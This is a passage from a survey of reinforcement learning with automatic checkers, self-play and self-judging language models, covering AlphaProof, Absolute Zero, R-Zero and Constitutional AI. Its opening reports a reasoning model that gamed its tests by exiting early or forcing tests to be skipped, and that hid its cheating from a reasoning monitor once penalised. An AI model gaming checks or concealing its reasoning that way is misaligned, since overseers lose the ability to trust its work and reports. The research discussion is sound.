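Flattery doesn't affect a program that checks answers, but the program tests only for what its author specified. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) notes that a program that checks only final answers gives the same reward to a careful derivation and a guess with invented reasoning when both reach the correct answer. Models that can edit files or run commands have more ways to get reward without solving the task, including changing the tests.

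In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) describe a case from the training of one of the company's own reasoning models. The model was supposed to write code that passed a set of tests. It learned to end the program before all the tests had run, which the flawed checker counted as a success. It also learned to raise an error that made the testing software skip the tests. Both tricks worked on many tasks, so the model could pass without solving them.

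The model often wrote down its plan to cheat, and a second model that read this reasoning could catch the cheating. But when the researchers penalised such plans during training, the model eventually learned to cheat without mentioning it.

GRPO's formula helps explain why such tricks can spread. If one attempt in eight cheats successfully and the other seven honestly fail, the cheat has an advantage of +2.65. If four of those seven honest attempts succeed instead, its advantage is only +0.77. GRPO therefore reinforces cheating most strongly on problems the model can't yet solve, and a trick that works everywhere is reinforced on all of them. Developers can fix a flaw once they notice it, but they can't detect it from the reward alone, which rises just as it would if the model were improving.

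## AlphaProof: the AlphaZero method applied to formal mathematics

DeepSeek left proofs out of R1-Zero's training, but a program can easily check proofs written in a formal language, where every step must follow exact rules. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned to write such proofs with a version of the AlphaZero algorithm. In 2024 it solved three problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for school students.

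### A one-line theorem in Lean

Lean is a language for writing mathematics, together with a program that checks it. Here is a very simple theorem in Lean:

∀ P Q, P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P

For any statements P and Q, if "P and Q" is true, then "Q and P" is true. Lean accepts this proof:

fun P Q ⟨hp, hq⟩ ↦ ⟨hq, hp⟩

The proof is a function that takes a proof of "P and Q", which is a pair of hp (a proof of P) and hq (a proof of Q), and returns the pair in the opposite order. Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, checks that the output is what the theorem requires. The kernel would reject ⟨hp, hq⟩ because it has a proof of P where the theorem requires a proof of Q.

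Tests run a program on a limited number of inputs, but the kernel's check covers every P and Q at once. The check works the same way for a proof with a million lines.

### A proof as a game

People usually build Lean proofs from tactics, commands that each carry out one step. After each tactic, Lean displays what remains to be proved. OpenAI compared this to a game when describing an earlier Lean prover, and AlphaProof takes the comparison literally. The state is what remains to be proved, a move is a tactic, and the game is won when Lean accepts the finished proof. For the theorem above, it could go like this:

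| Move | What remains to be proved |
| --- | --- |
| Start | If P ∧ Q, then Q ∧ P, for all P and Q |
| intro P Q h | Q ∧ P, given h, a proof of P ∧ Q |
| constructor | Two separate goals, Q and P, each given h |
| exact h.2 | P |
| exact h.1 | Nothing |

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the system in detail. Each tactic earns a reward of −1, which favours short proofs. When a goal splits into parts, only the longest branch counts, so the proof above scores −3 although it has four tactics. This favours splitting problems evenly. Two five-step parts together score −5, while a nine-step part and a one-step part together score −9.

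AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters. It reads the state as text, suggests tactics and estimates how many steps are left. The search then uses nearly the same rule as AlphaZero to decide which tactic to explore, but with some changes:

- A Go player has at most 362 possible moves, while a tactic can be any piece of text. The search therefore tries only a sample of the network's suggestions, discards those that Lean rejects, and samples more in states it visits often.
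- When a goal splits, every part needs a proof. The search gives priority to the part that looks hardest, since the others are useless without it. A split is a little like the opponent's turn in Go, where a winning plan needs an answer to every reply.
- AlphaProof never has to commit to a move, because nobody is waiting to reply. It keeps one search tree until it finds a proof or runs out of time.

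### Eighty million problems

In Go, every game starts from the same empty board, and the program plays a copy of itself, which is an opponent of the right strength. A prover has no such starting position or opponent, so it needs many statements to prove, and people had written far too few in Lean.

DeepMind therefore trained a version of its Gemini 1.5 Pro language model to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean. Experts first translated about 2,500 problems by hand. The model then practised on problems that had a correct translation, and a weak version of AlphaProof tried to prove each new translation equivalent to the correct one. Translations it proved equivalent became training data, much as right answers did in STaR. The model eventually turned about 1 million problems into 80 million Lean statements, including many different translations of the same problem.

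Many of the model's translations were wrong. Experts checked its translations of 50 representative Olympiad problems and found 60% correct, with 81% correct in algebra and 33% in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

Translation errors mattered surprisingly little for training. Suppose a problem is to prove that a − b + b = a, and the translation makes a and b natural numbers. Lean defines subtraction of natural numbers so that 2 − 3 is 0, so the translated statement is false: with a = 2 and b = 3, the left side is 3. A false statement is still a good exercise because AlphaProof can try to disprove it. The program was randomly assigned to prove or disprove each statement, and Lean checked the result either way.

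### The main training run

The network first learned from 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then from about 300,000 steps in human proofs from Mathlib, a large public library of mathematics in Lean. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, AlphaProof therefore began with a good deal of human knowledge.

In the main run, a scheduling program helped keep the problems at a suitable difficulty for AlphaProof, as an evenly matched opponent does in Go. It favoured statements that AlphaProof hadn't tried much or solved only some of the time, and seldom returned to those AlphaProof always solved. When AlphaProof failed on a statement, the scheduler allowed a longer search on the next attempt, up to a limit.

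AlphaProof discarded its failed attempts and trained its network to predict the tactics in finished proofs and disproofs, mixed with some of the human steps. AlphaGo Zero could learn from lost games too, but a failed search for a proof is less informative because the statement may be false or the search may have been too short.

This run used about 80,000 TPU-days of computation, equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's AI chips (TPUs) for 20 days. Translating the problems took about 100,000 TPU-days. As training progressed, AlphaProof solved more problems it had never seen and needed less search to solve them, so the network had learned some of what it previously had to find by searching.

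### Practising on variants of one problem

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof trains again after receiving the problem. Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of variants of it in Lean, such as special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps. AlphaProof then repeats its usual training on these variants and the original until it solves the original or runs out of time.

Hubert and colleagues tested this on 258 past Olympiad problems, excluding geometry, and 189 problems from the Putnam, an American contest for undergraduates:

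| Method and average chip time per problem | Olympiad | Putnam |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search, 2 minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The last row uses 1,000 times as much computation as the 12-hour search. There is no result for a search of that length, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the variants rather than the extra computation. Even with 500 days, AlphaProof solved only 20% of the Olympiad's combinatorics problems, compared with 73% in algebra and 76% in number theory.

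### The 2024 Olympiad

DeepMind froze AlphaProof's settings before the 2024 problems came out. Experts then translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. For problems that asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini proposed 500 candidates and AlphaProof tried to rule out the wrong ones. It quickly disproved about 99% of them on one problem but only 7% on another.

AlphaProof solved both algebra problems and the number theory problem, but neither of the combinatorics problems. One of the three it solved was the hardest in the competition, which only five contestants solved. Each solution took two to three days of training on variants of the problem, while contestants get nine hours for all six problems.

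A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, because Mathlib lacked many of the concepts needed even to state such problems. Two independent mathematicians gave all four solutions full marks, for a total of 28 points out of 42, including 21 for AlphaProof's solutions. The total was one point short of gold, and Google DeepMind (2024) announced it as the first AI performance at silver-medal level.

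Experts helped AlphaProof by translating the problems into Lean by hand. One of the combinatorics problems was so hard to express in Lean that they failed on the first day. But their help may not have been decisive, because in a side experiment DeepMind's translation model also produced correct versions of the three problems AlphaProof solved.

### Using a verifier for programs

The same approach can work for computer programs if a formal specification replaces the tests. A specification states which inputs are allowed and what must be true of the output. A verifier tries to prove that the program meets the specification for every allowed input. In *Propose, Solve, Verify*, Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) used Verus, a verifier for programs written in Rust, and had a model write both new specifications and programs to meet them.

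Wilf and colleagues started with 274 specifications derived from human-written problems. In each round, the solver, a model with 3 billion parameters, made ten attempts at every problem. They then fine-tuned the original model on one verified solution to each solved problem. Next, they gave the proposer examples labelled by how often the solver had succeeded, and it generated new specifications at four levels of difficulty.

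They chose fine-tuning on successes over GRPO because Verus fails to verify some correct programs, although it accepts only programs that meet their specifications. GRPO would make those correct programs less likely, while fine-tuning on successes leaves them out of training.

The table gives the share of problems solved in one attempt:

| Test problems | Trained on starting problems only | New problems added, solutions verified | New problems added, solutions not verified |
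| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The 274 starting problems | 34.5% | 65.6% | 31.8% |
| MBPP (78 problems) | 11.0% | 25.3% | 11.3% |
| HumanEval (85 functions) | 11.0% | 16.2% | 7.8% |

The new problems roughly doubled performance on the first two sets, but the gain disappeared without the verifier. Wilf and colleagues also report a 9.6-fold gain, from 3.8% to 36.8%, when they started from the MBPP problems themselves. That gain is large in large part because the baseline was weak, and the average in this setting was 1.9-fold.

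Training in rounds also helped. With 1,000 new problems in total, the solver reached 21.0% on the starting set when it trained on them all at once and 42.3% when they were spread over five rounds. The difficulty labels mattered less, perhaps because the proposer followed them only loosely. The solver succeeded on 55% of attempts at problems labeled easy and 36% of attempts at those labeled hard.

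### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

A verifier can't detect when a specification fails to capture what its writer intended. If the specification requires only that a sorting program's output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. Lean has the same limitation. Hubert and colleagues had to correct a standard set of Lean exercises because some were false as written or had contradictory assumptions, from which anything can be proved.

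A faulty translation of a theorem into formal language does little harm in training, but it can make the resulting proof worthless to someone who wanted the original theorem proved. People still have to check the translation, but this is much less work than checking the proof, because they need to read only the formal statement and the definitions it uses.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, describe a further problem when an AI translates a written proof. If the AI translates the statement correctly and Lean accepts the proof, the theorem is true. But the AI may have changed the argument to get it accepted, so the written proof could still be wrong. They found that the Lean proof differs from the written one in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach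 to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, but by a different argument from the written proof. OpenAI suggested that its models may have found two proofs.

### The mathematical results of 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns problems with many constraints to satisfy at once, and holds roughly that even a poor approximate solution can be extremely hard to find (Quanta Magazine, *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof, Researchers Raced to Beat*, 2026). This proof has a Lean version, as do some but not all of the others (Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026). Almost nobody had understood any of the proofs at that point. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without help from AI.

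In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified the statement and the proof a day later. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, and International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved that statement.

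AlphaProof searches for proofs in Lean from the start, whereas OpenAI's models often seem to use Lean later. For ten results that OpenAI announced in August, a model found the arguments, people prepared the papers with its help, and the model then translated them into Lean, according to a company statement quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. OpenAI followed the same order for its proof that Yang–Mills theory, a basis of particle physics, is mathematically sound. The written proof dates from 9 September and the Lean version was finished on 16 October, according to a company statement in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026).

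This doesn't rule out Lean as a judge during training, but little is public about how OpenAI and Anthropic trained these models. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the OpenAI team that reached gold-medal level at the 2025 Olympiad said it used general-purpose reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to verify, without formal tools. In May 2026, OpenAI said that a general-purpose reasoning model, not one trained specifically for mathematics, had disproved a geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős. An OpenAI researcher had said in February that the company was training a model to reason more rigorously for many hours, but didn't explain what the model was rewarded for.

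There seems to be no public evidence that self-play produced any of these results. In Globes' *Approaching super-intelligence*, the computer scientist Amnon Shashua calls them an "AlphaGo Zero moment" for mathematics, but he means that the ideas look alien to experts, not that the systems learned the way AlphaGo Zero did.

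## Absolute Zero and its successors: models that write their own tasks

R1-Zero and AlphaProof practised on problems that came from people, either directly or in translation. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to do without such problems. One language model wrote and solved short programming tasks, and a Python interpreter, the software that runs Python programs, checked the answers. The researchers supplied only one task, a program that returns its input unchanged, and they note that the model could have started without it.

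The model has two roles. As the proposer it writes tasks, and as the solver it attempts them. Unlike the two sides in Go, the roles aren't direct opponents, because the proposer earns nothing for a task that the solver always fails. (Some researchers use "self-play" more broadly. In SPIN, for example, a model learns to tell its own answers from human ones.)

### Three tasks from one program

Each task comes from a program, an input and the output that the program returns. Take a program that sorts a list and drops repeated numbers. For the input [3, 1, 3], it returns [1, 3]. The solver sees part of this and has to work out the rest:

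| Task | What the solver sees | What it must supply | How Python checks it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deduction | Program and input | The output | Compares it with the real output |
| Abduction | Program and output | An input | Runs the program on it and accepts any input that gives the right output |
| Induction | Some inputs with their outputs, and a short description | A program | Runs it on further inputs that the solver hasn't seen |

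For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes a program and an input. The system runs the program twice in Python to get the output, and rejects it if it crashes, gives two different outputs or uses certain unsafe packages. Whatever the program returns is the right answer, so the proposer doesn't need to work it out, although the task may still be pointless.

The solver earns a reward of 1 for a right answer. To score a new task, the solver attempts it several times. If the solver succeeds in a fraction r of the attempts, the proposer earns 1 − r, but the proposer earns 0 if the solver always succeeds or always fails. The proposer therefore earns 0.875 for a task that the solver gets right once in eight attempts.

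Zhao and colleagues trained coding versions of Qwen2.5. The average score on standard coding and mathematics tests rose by 5.7 points for the 3-billion-parameter model, 10.2 for the 7-billion and 13.2 for the 14-billion. Most of the gain was in mathematics, although the models had practised only on code. The 7-billion-parameter model's average rose from 23.9 to 39.1 in mathematics and from 56.6 to 61.6 in coding.

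That model's overall average beat the best of the similar models that other researchers trained on human-written problems by 1.8 points. Several of those models did better in mathematics, where the best scored 45.8. Llama 3.1 8B gained only 3.2 points from Absolute Zero, compared with 4.5 from training on human-written problems, so the method's benefit seems to depend a good deal on the base model.

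Learning to write better tasks contributed little. The full method raised the score of the general 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 39.8 to 46.8. When Zhao and colleagues trained the model only to solve tasks, it still reached 45.4, which is 80% of the gain. The variety of tasks mattered more, since the model reached only 43.3 when it trained on deduction tasks alone.

### When a vote replaces the interpreter

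*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a majority vote to answer mathematics questions written in ordinary language, since these don't come with a program that returns the answer. It starts with two copies of a base model, a proposer that writes the questions and a solver that answers each one ten times. The most common answer becomes the answer key, and the solver trains with GRPO, the algorithm behind R1-Zero, to give that answer more often. The two copies take turns training, and the solver practises only on questions where between three and seven of its ten answers matched the most common one.

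A vote among ten answers works well when mistakes are scattered. If the solver is right 40% of the time and no single wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time, the right answer will usually win. But all ten answers come from the same model, which may make the same mistake repeatedly.

Suppose the right answer to a question is 12. The solver answers 14 six times, 12 three times and 16 once. The vote makes 14 the answer key, and the question passes the filter because six answers agree. If the solver gives the same mix in training, each 14 has an advantage of +0.82 and each 12 has an advantage of −1.22. Training therefore makes the right answer rarer, and the wrong one will probably win the next vote more easily. This is the fixed blind spot from the first section, except that the judge and the policy are now the same model.

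Huang and colleagues checked the voted answers to samples of 200 questions against GPT-4o's answers, which they treated as correct. In the first round, 79% of the voted answers were right, although the base model got only 48% of the questions right by itself. Voting was more accurate than a typical attempt, which helps explain how the solver could improve. As the questions got harder, the share of voted answers that were right fell to 69% in the second round and 63% in the third.

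Among newer variants, *J-Zero* (2026) replaces the vote with a model judge that scores the solver. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) keeps the vote but pools answers from several versions of the solver. It also gives the proposer an extra reward for questions on which those versions disagree. But disagreement can't expose a mistake that every version makes.

### Why half-solved tasks teach most

R-Zero's proposer earns

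1 − 2|r − 1/2|

less a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. If r is 0.25, it is 0.25 away from one half, so the reward is 1 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. The table compares this with Absolute Zero's rule and with the strength of the training signal under GRPO:

| Solve rate r | Absolute Zero's reward | R-Zero's reward | Average size of the solver's advantages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
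| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column ignores the signs of the advantages and equals 2√(r(1 − r)). A task that the solver gets right half the time has the most contrast between good and bad attempts, so it changes the solver most. An even game of Go is informative for the same reason. But the signal is nearly as strong when the solver succeeds a quarter of the time, so R-Zero's reward penalises harder tasks more than this difference justifies.

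A strong signal can also come from a question the model can learn nothing from. In R-Zero, r is the share of answers that agree with the majority, which may differ from the share that are right. A vague question with two equally plausible readings could split the answers evenly and earn the full reward.

### Early peaks and narrowing tasks

R-Zero's models improved quickly and then got worse. The table gives their average scores on mathematics tests after successive numbers of training steps:

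| Qwen3 base model | Start | 15 steps | 30 steps | 45 steps | 60 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion parameters | 16.77 | 27.39 | 27.15 | 25.05 | 25.15 |
| 1.7 billion | 32.71 | 39.19 | 39.20 | 37.03 | 38.27 |
| 4 billion | 42.58 | 48.06 | 48.44 | 49.07 | 46.52 |

The largest model gained 6.49 points at its peak, 5.48 of them in the first 15 steps. Its overall average, which also covers tests outside mathematics, peaked even earlier. On the *R-Zero* project page, the score goes from 27.10 to 34.27 after the first round, 34.92 after the second and 34.64 after the third.

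Wrong answer keys probably contribute to the decline, but the tasks also get narrower. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, measured how varied the wording of R-Zero's questions was. Their index fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps, then rose, but only because the questions had become extremely long. Long questions contain more distinct pairs of words and are harder to answer, so the proposer could raise both the index and the difficulty without requiring deeper reasoning. Four of the researchers had also worked on R-Zero.

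Exact answer keys don't prevent this kind of failure. Zhao and colleagues tried a version of Absolute Zero in which the proposer was supposed to write a program f that did something further with the result of an earlier program g. It often wrote an f that just returned g(x), so the new task was no harder than the old one, and the researchers dropped this version. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem more broadly, as a tendency to write trivial tasks like f(x) = x.

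### Learnable information

Liu and colleagues argue that these loops stall when they produce more data without giving the model more to learn. Their ICML position paper uses a measure called epiplexity. To calculate it, they train a model on some data and record its prediction error on each token the first time the model sees that token. They then subtract the finished model's error on the same tokens. The total difference is large if the model had to learn a lot to reach its final accuracy.

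Here is a simplified example with four tokens, where a loss of 0 means perfect prediction:

| Data | Loss at first sight | Loss after training | Learnable information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repetitive | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 |
| Structured | 5, 4, 3, 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 6 |
| Random | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0 |

A real model could also memorise random data, which would lower its final loss. Liu and colleagues therefore use held-out data to decide when in training to take the measurement. The result depends on the model as well as the data, because a pattern that a large model can learn may be effectively noise for a small one.

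Self-play can teach a model something new even though a closed loop adds no information in the strict sense. Computation can turn information already in the loop into something learnable, as when AlphaGo Zero learned strong play from the rules of Go. Checking an answer can also be much easier than finding it, so a weak proposer can set tasks for a stronger solver. For example, the proposer can multiply two large primes and ask the solver to recover them from the product, which is much harder.

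Liu and colleagues ran two small experiments with Absolute Zero's three kinds of task. In the first, which varied the models, stronger proposers wrote tasks with more learnable information, and induction tasks contained much more of it than the other two kinds. As the solver got larger, the measured information rose and then fell. In the second, which repeated self-play for many rounds, the information fluctuated sharply instead of rising, while the solver got worse and the proposer's tasks became less varied.

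They propose three remedies:

- The proposer and the judge should keep pace with the solver. For example, a stronger solver could produce solutions from which the model then writes new questions.
- The model should grow, or get more computation for each answer, as the tasks become richer.
- The proposer should look for outside information that suits what the solver currently finds difficult.

The experiments support the diagnosis better than the remedies. They show that learnable information doesn't necessarily rise in this kind of loop, but not that a lack of it causes the decline, since a proposer that collapses for any other reason would also write data with less to learn. Liu and colleagues didn't run a loop with any of the remedies.

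The second remedy is also hard to reconcile with the first experiment, in which the largest solvers extracted less information from the same data. Liu and colleagues suggest that these solvers memorised the tasks instead of learning the patterns in them. If they are right, a larger model would help only if the tasks improved as well. They also acknowledge that epiplexity is new, that few people have tested it, and that it can count structure that doesn't help with the task.

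### Practising for one hard problem

*Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) uses self-play for the narrower purpose of solving a single programming problem, with no way to check answers to it. A proposer reads the problem and writes easier or related ones, a solver practises on those, and the trained solver then attempts the original. Both roles use Qwen3 8B, each with its own small set of added parameters.

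One target problem is to find, for each number in a list, the largest possible greatest common divisor of a group of K numbers from the list that includes it. The proposer wrote a practice problem about finding the largest integer that divides at least K numbers in the list, and another about counting how many of the numbers each divisor divides. Together, the two practice problems cover most of the steps in a good solution to the target problem.

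The proposer first writes a reference program, then a problem statement and test inputs to match it. Python runs the program to get the expected outputs. As in Absolute Zero, this gives a reliable answer key even if the program would be wrong for the original problem. The proposer's reward is the same as R-Zero's, but here r is the share of attempts that pass the tests.

Yoshiyama and colleagues tested the method on competition problems from 2025, choosing ones that Qwen3 8B solved at least once in 512 attempts but less than 70% of the time. Self-play raised the share of correct submissions by 35 percentage points without a verifier for the target problem. Most of the improvement came in the first 10 training steps.

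Voting is a useful comparison because, like self-play, it doesn't need a list of correct answers. Voting did slightly better than self-play when the correct answer was the most common one, but its accuracy dropped sharply and self-play did better when the correct answer was the second most common. So practice on related problems can correct some shared mistakes that voting would select.

But self-play gained almost nothing on problems that the base model solved in 10% of attempts or fewer. For some of these problems, enough attempts would probably include a right answer that a good verifier could pick out. With the strongest verifiers, sampling from the base model worked slightly better on these problems than self-play.

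The 35-point gain is therefore mostly a gain in reliability, as in many of the experiments on R1-Zero's method. "No verifier" applies only to the target problem, since Python still checks all the practice problems. The model also has to be trained again for each new problem, which would be worthwhile only for valuable ones.

### Starting from random parameters

Every language model so far in this section was first pretrained on human text. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with two small networks with random parameters, a generator and a learner. The generator writes programs in a very simple language that can in principle express any computation. Every string of instructions in this language runs without error and produces a sequence of bytes, the numbers from 0 to 255 that computers use to store text, sound and images. The learner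 trains to predict the next byte in these sequences.

The researchers first considered rewarding the generator for sequences that were hard to predict. But random bytes are as hard to predict as anything can be, and there is nothing in them to learn. They chose a reward that depends on what the learner has recently managed to learn:

reward = |(the learner's gradient on the new sequence) · (its recent change in parameters)|

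The gradient is the direction in which moving the parameters changes the prediction error fastest. The recent change covers roughly the second half of training so far, and the formula also adjusts for each parameter's usual step size. A sequence the learner has mastered gives a gradient near zero. Noise can give a large gradient, but usually in an unrelated direction, so the product is small. The reward is high when a sequence would teach the learner more of the kind of thing it has been learning.

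The generator soon found programs that produce recognisable patterns. Its first Fibonacci sequence appeared in round 512, whereas random sampling would have needed more than 53,000 rounds on average. The learner also got better at predicting text, images, music and speech, although it had never trained on any of them. Its error followed the form

error = E + A / C^α

where C is the amount of computation, E is a floor and A and α are constants. If α were 0.1, for example, ten times as much computation would remove about 21% of the error above the floor. Cowsik and colleagues found values of α similar to those from training on natural data. This means that the two kinds of training improve at similar rates, not that they reach the same accuracy.

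The learner improved much more slowly when the researchers sampled programs at random from the same language instead of adapting the tasks to the learner. Sequences from hand-designed grammars gave better results on text and computer code, but worse results on images, music and speech.

The learner could also pick up new tasks from examples, without further training. After seeing enough examples, it reversed strings with nearly 100% accuracy. But it can't learn facts about the world, such as the name of a president, from computation alone. This is one reason its error can't fall below a certain level. The models were also tiny, with under 25 million parameters. The researchers used some web text and DNA sequences to choose training settings, but never to train the models.

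This experiment gives some support to Liu and colleagues' measure but less to their remedies. Cowsik and colleagues trained fresh learners of a fixed size on the output of successive generators. Later generators produced data with steadily more learnable information, and learners trained on it predicted natural data better. This happened without adding outside information or enlarging the learner. The loop may still stall at larger scales, but a better reward for the proposer seems to be another way to keep it going, at least for a while.

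### Tasks from documents and searches

A proposer that works from documents can write questions about things the model hasn't learned. In SPICE, a 2025 method that Yu and colleagues compare with their own, the proposer reads a passage and writes a question whose answer is in it. The solver has to answer without seeing the passage. New documents keep the tasks varied by supplying new subjects, and they provide an answer key that doesn't depend on the solver's answers. If most of those answers share a mistake, they can still be marked wrong using the passage.

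Yu and colleagues' own method, R-Few, adds human-written questions to R-Zero. The proposer sees up to five of them as examples, and the solver practises on them along with the proposer's questions. The table gives averages over nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning:

| Method | Outside source | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | – | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| Absolute Zero | Python | 46.9 | 52.8 |
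| R-Zero | None | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| SPICE | Documents | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| R-Few | About 2,300 human questions | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few | About 11,600 human questions | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner | 232,000 human questions | 54.3 | 56.0 |

Both kinds of outside material raised scores by 1.4 to 3.2 points over R-Zero. The larger R-Few model did slightly better than General-Reasoner, which used 20 times as many human questions. Yu and colleagues took the scores for Absolute Zero and SPICE from an earlier paper, so small differences between methods may not mean much. R-Few's questions did not become longer or less varied during training, which suggests that even a few human examples can keep a proposer from drifting.

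Search engines offer a larger and more current source. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains a proposer to write questions that require several searches and a solver to answer them, and reports that the resulting agents match or exceed ones trained on human-written questions. But Liu and colleagues report that Dr. Zero's performance also peaked early and then declined. They argue that the proposer has to learn what to look for as the solver improves, so attaching a search engine to the loop isn't enough.

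## Models that judge their own answers

A Python interpreter can check what a program returns, but not whether a reply is polite or whether a model should have refused a request. InstructGPT's contractors made judgements like these. Language models can make them too, and in some methods the model being trained is also the judge.

### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had people compare answers for helpfulness and a model compare them for harmfulness. People had made both comparisons for earlier assistants at Anthropic. The model judged harm using 16 written principles. Under one of them, it picks the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give.

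Training had two stages:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answered prompts that were meant to provoke harmful replies. It then criticised its own answer in light of a randomly chosen principle and rewrote it, four times in all. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.
2. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt. A feedback model read both answers and one principle, and gave a probability that each was the better one. A reward model learned from these probabilities and from the human comparisons of helpfulness, and the policy then trained against it, much as in InstructGPT.

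In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. The model first recommends an app. It then writes a critique saying that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal, and rewrites its answer to advise against it.

People still supplied the principles, a few worked examples, 42,496 of the provocative prompts and 135,296 comparisons of helpfulness. The model supplied 182,831 comparisons of harm. Sixteen short principles can't define harm in detail, so most of the model's knowledge of what is harmful presumably came from the human-written text in its pretraining.

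Crowdworkers judged the resulting models less harmful than models trained on human comparisons of harm. But these crowdworkers had instructions to prefer an answer that explained its objections over an evasive one. The people who produced the older training data had no such instructions, and probably rewarded evasiveness. The result is therefore weak evidence that the model judged harm better than people do. It does illustrate a practical advantage of written principles, which researchers can change without collecting new comparisons.

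The feedback model could also be overconfident. When it reasoned before choosing, its probabilities were mostly near 0% or 100%, and policies trained on them gave more extreme answers. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% worked better. Policies trained for too long over-optimised, adding phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers to provocative prompts.

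### AI feedback compared with human feedback

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 comparison by Lee and colleagues in which AI and human feedback worked about equally well. But when training with AI feedback gives a good result, the cause can be something simpler than the feedback.

In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues noticed that many open models had learned first from GPT-3.5's demonstrations and then from the preferences of GPT-4, a stronger model. They reproduced this procedure with several base models, using 10% of the prompts for demonstrations and the rest for feedback. Feedback from GPT-4 often raised win rates by more than 10 points over fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers alone.

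They then fine-tuned the base models on GPT-4's answers alone, without the feedback. These models did as well as the ones trained with feedback, or better. When GPT-4 supplied both the demonstrations and the feedback, the feedback added very little. The test should have favoured feedback, because GPT-4 also scored the final models. Most of the apparent benefit of AI feedback in this recipe therefore came from distillation, which passes on some of GPT-4's ability.

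Sharma and colleagues warn against applying this result to human feedback. People find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one, but for a language model, comparing can take more computation than writing because it has to read both answers first.

### A model as its own judge

Yuan and colleagues used no feedback from a stronger model. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, a base model from Meta, on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. To make the judging examples, they had a model score answers that people had already ranked, and kept the judgements that agreed with those rankings.

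The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each one out of 5, three times over, adding points for qualities such as relevance and clarity. The best and worst answers formed a pair for DPO, which produced the next model, and the process repeated. (A separate chat model, Llama 2-Chat, wrote the prompts.)

| Model | Added training data | Wins against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings |
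| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | Human-written answers | – | 65.1% |
| Round 1 | Judging examples | 9.94% | 78.7% |
| Round 2 | 3,964 pairs judged by round 1 | 15.38% | 80.4% |
| Round 3 | 6,942 pairs judged by round 2 | 20.44% | 81.7% |

Only rounds 2 and 3 used the model's own judgement. Its answers improved considerably in those rounds, but its judging improved by only 3 points, compared with 13.6 points from the examples based on human rankings. This gives some support to the idea that a better model becomes a better judge, which then trains a better model, but the effect on the judge was small.

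The win rate hadn't levelled off by round 3, although Yuan and colleagues expect it to eventually. Between rounds 1 and 3, scores on a ten-point scale rose by 0.34 for mathematics, code and reasoning, compared with 0.55 for other subjects, and accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. The starting data contained few such problems. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also reports that earlier self-rewarding methods do poorly in mathematics, and has the model judge each step of a solution instead of the whole answer.

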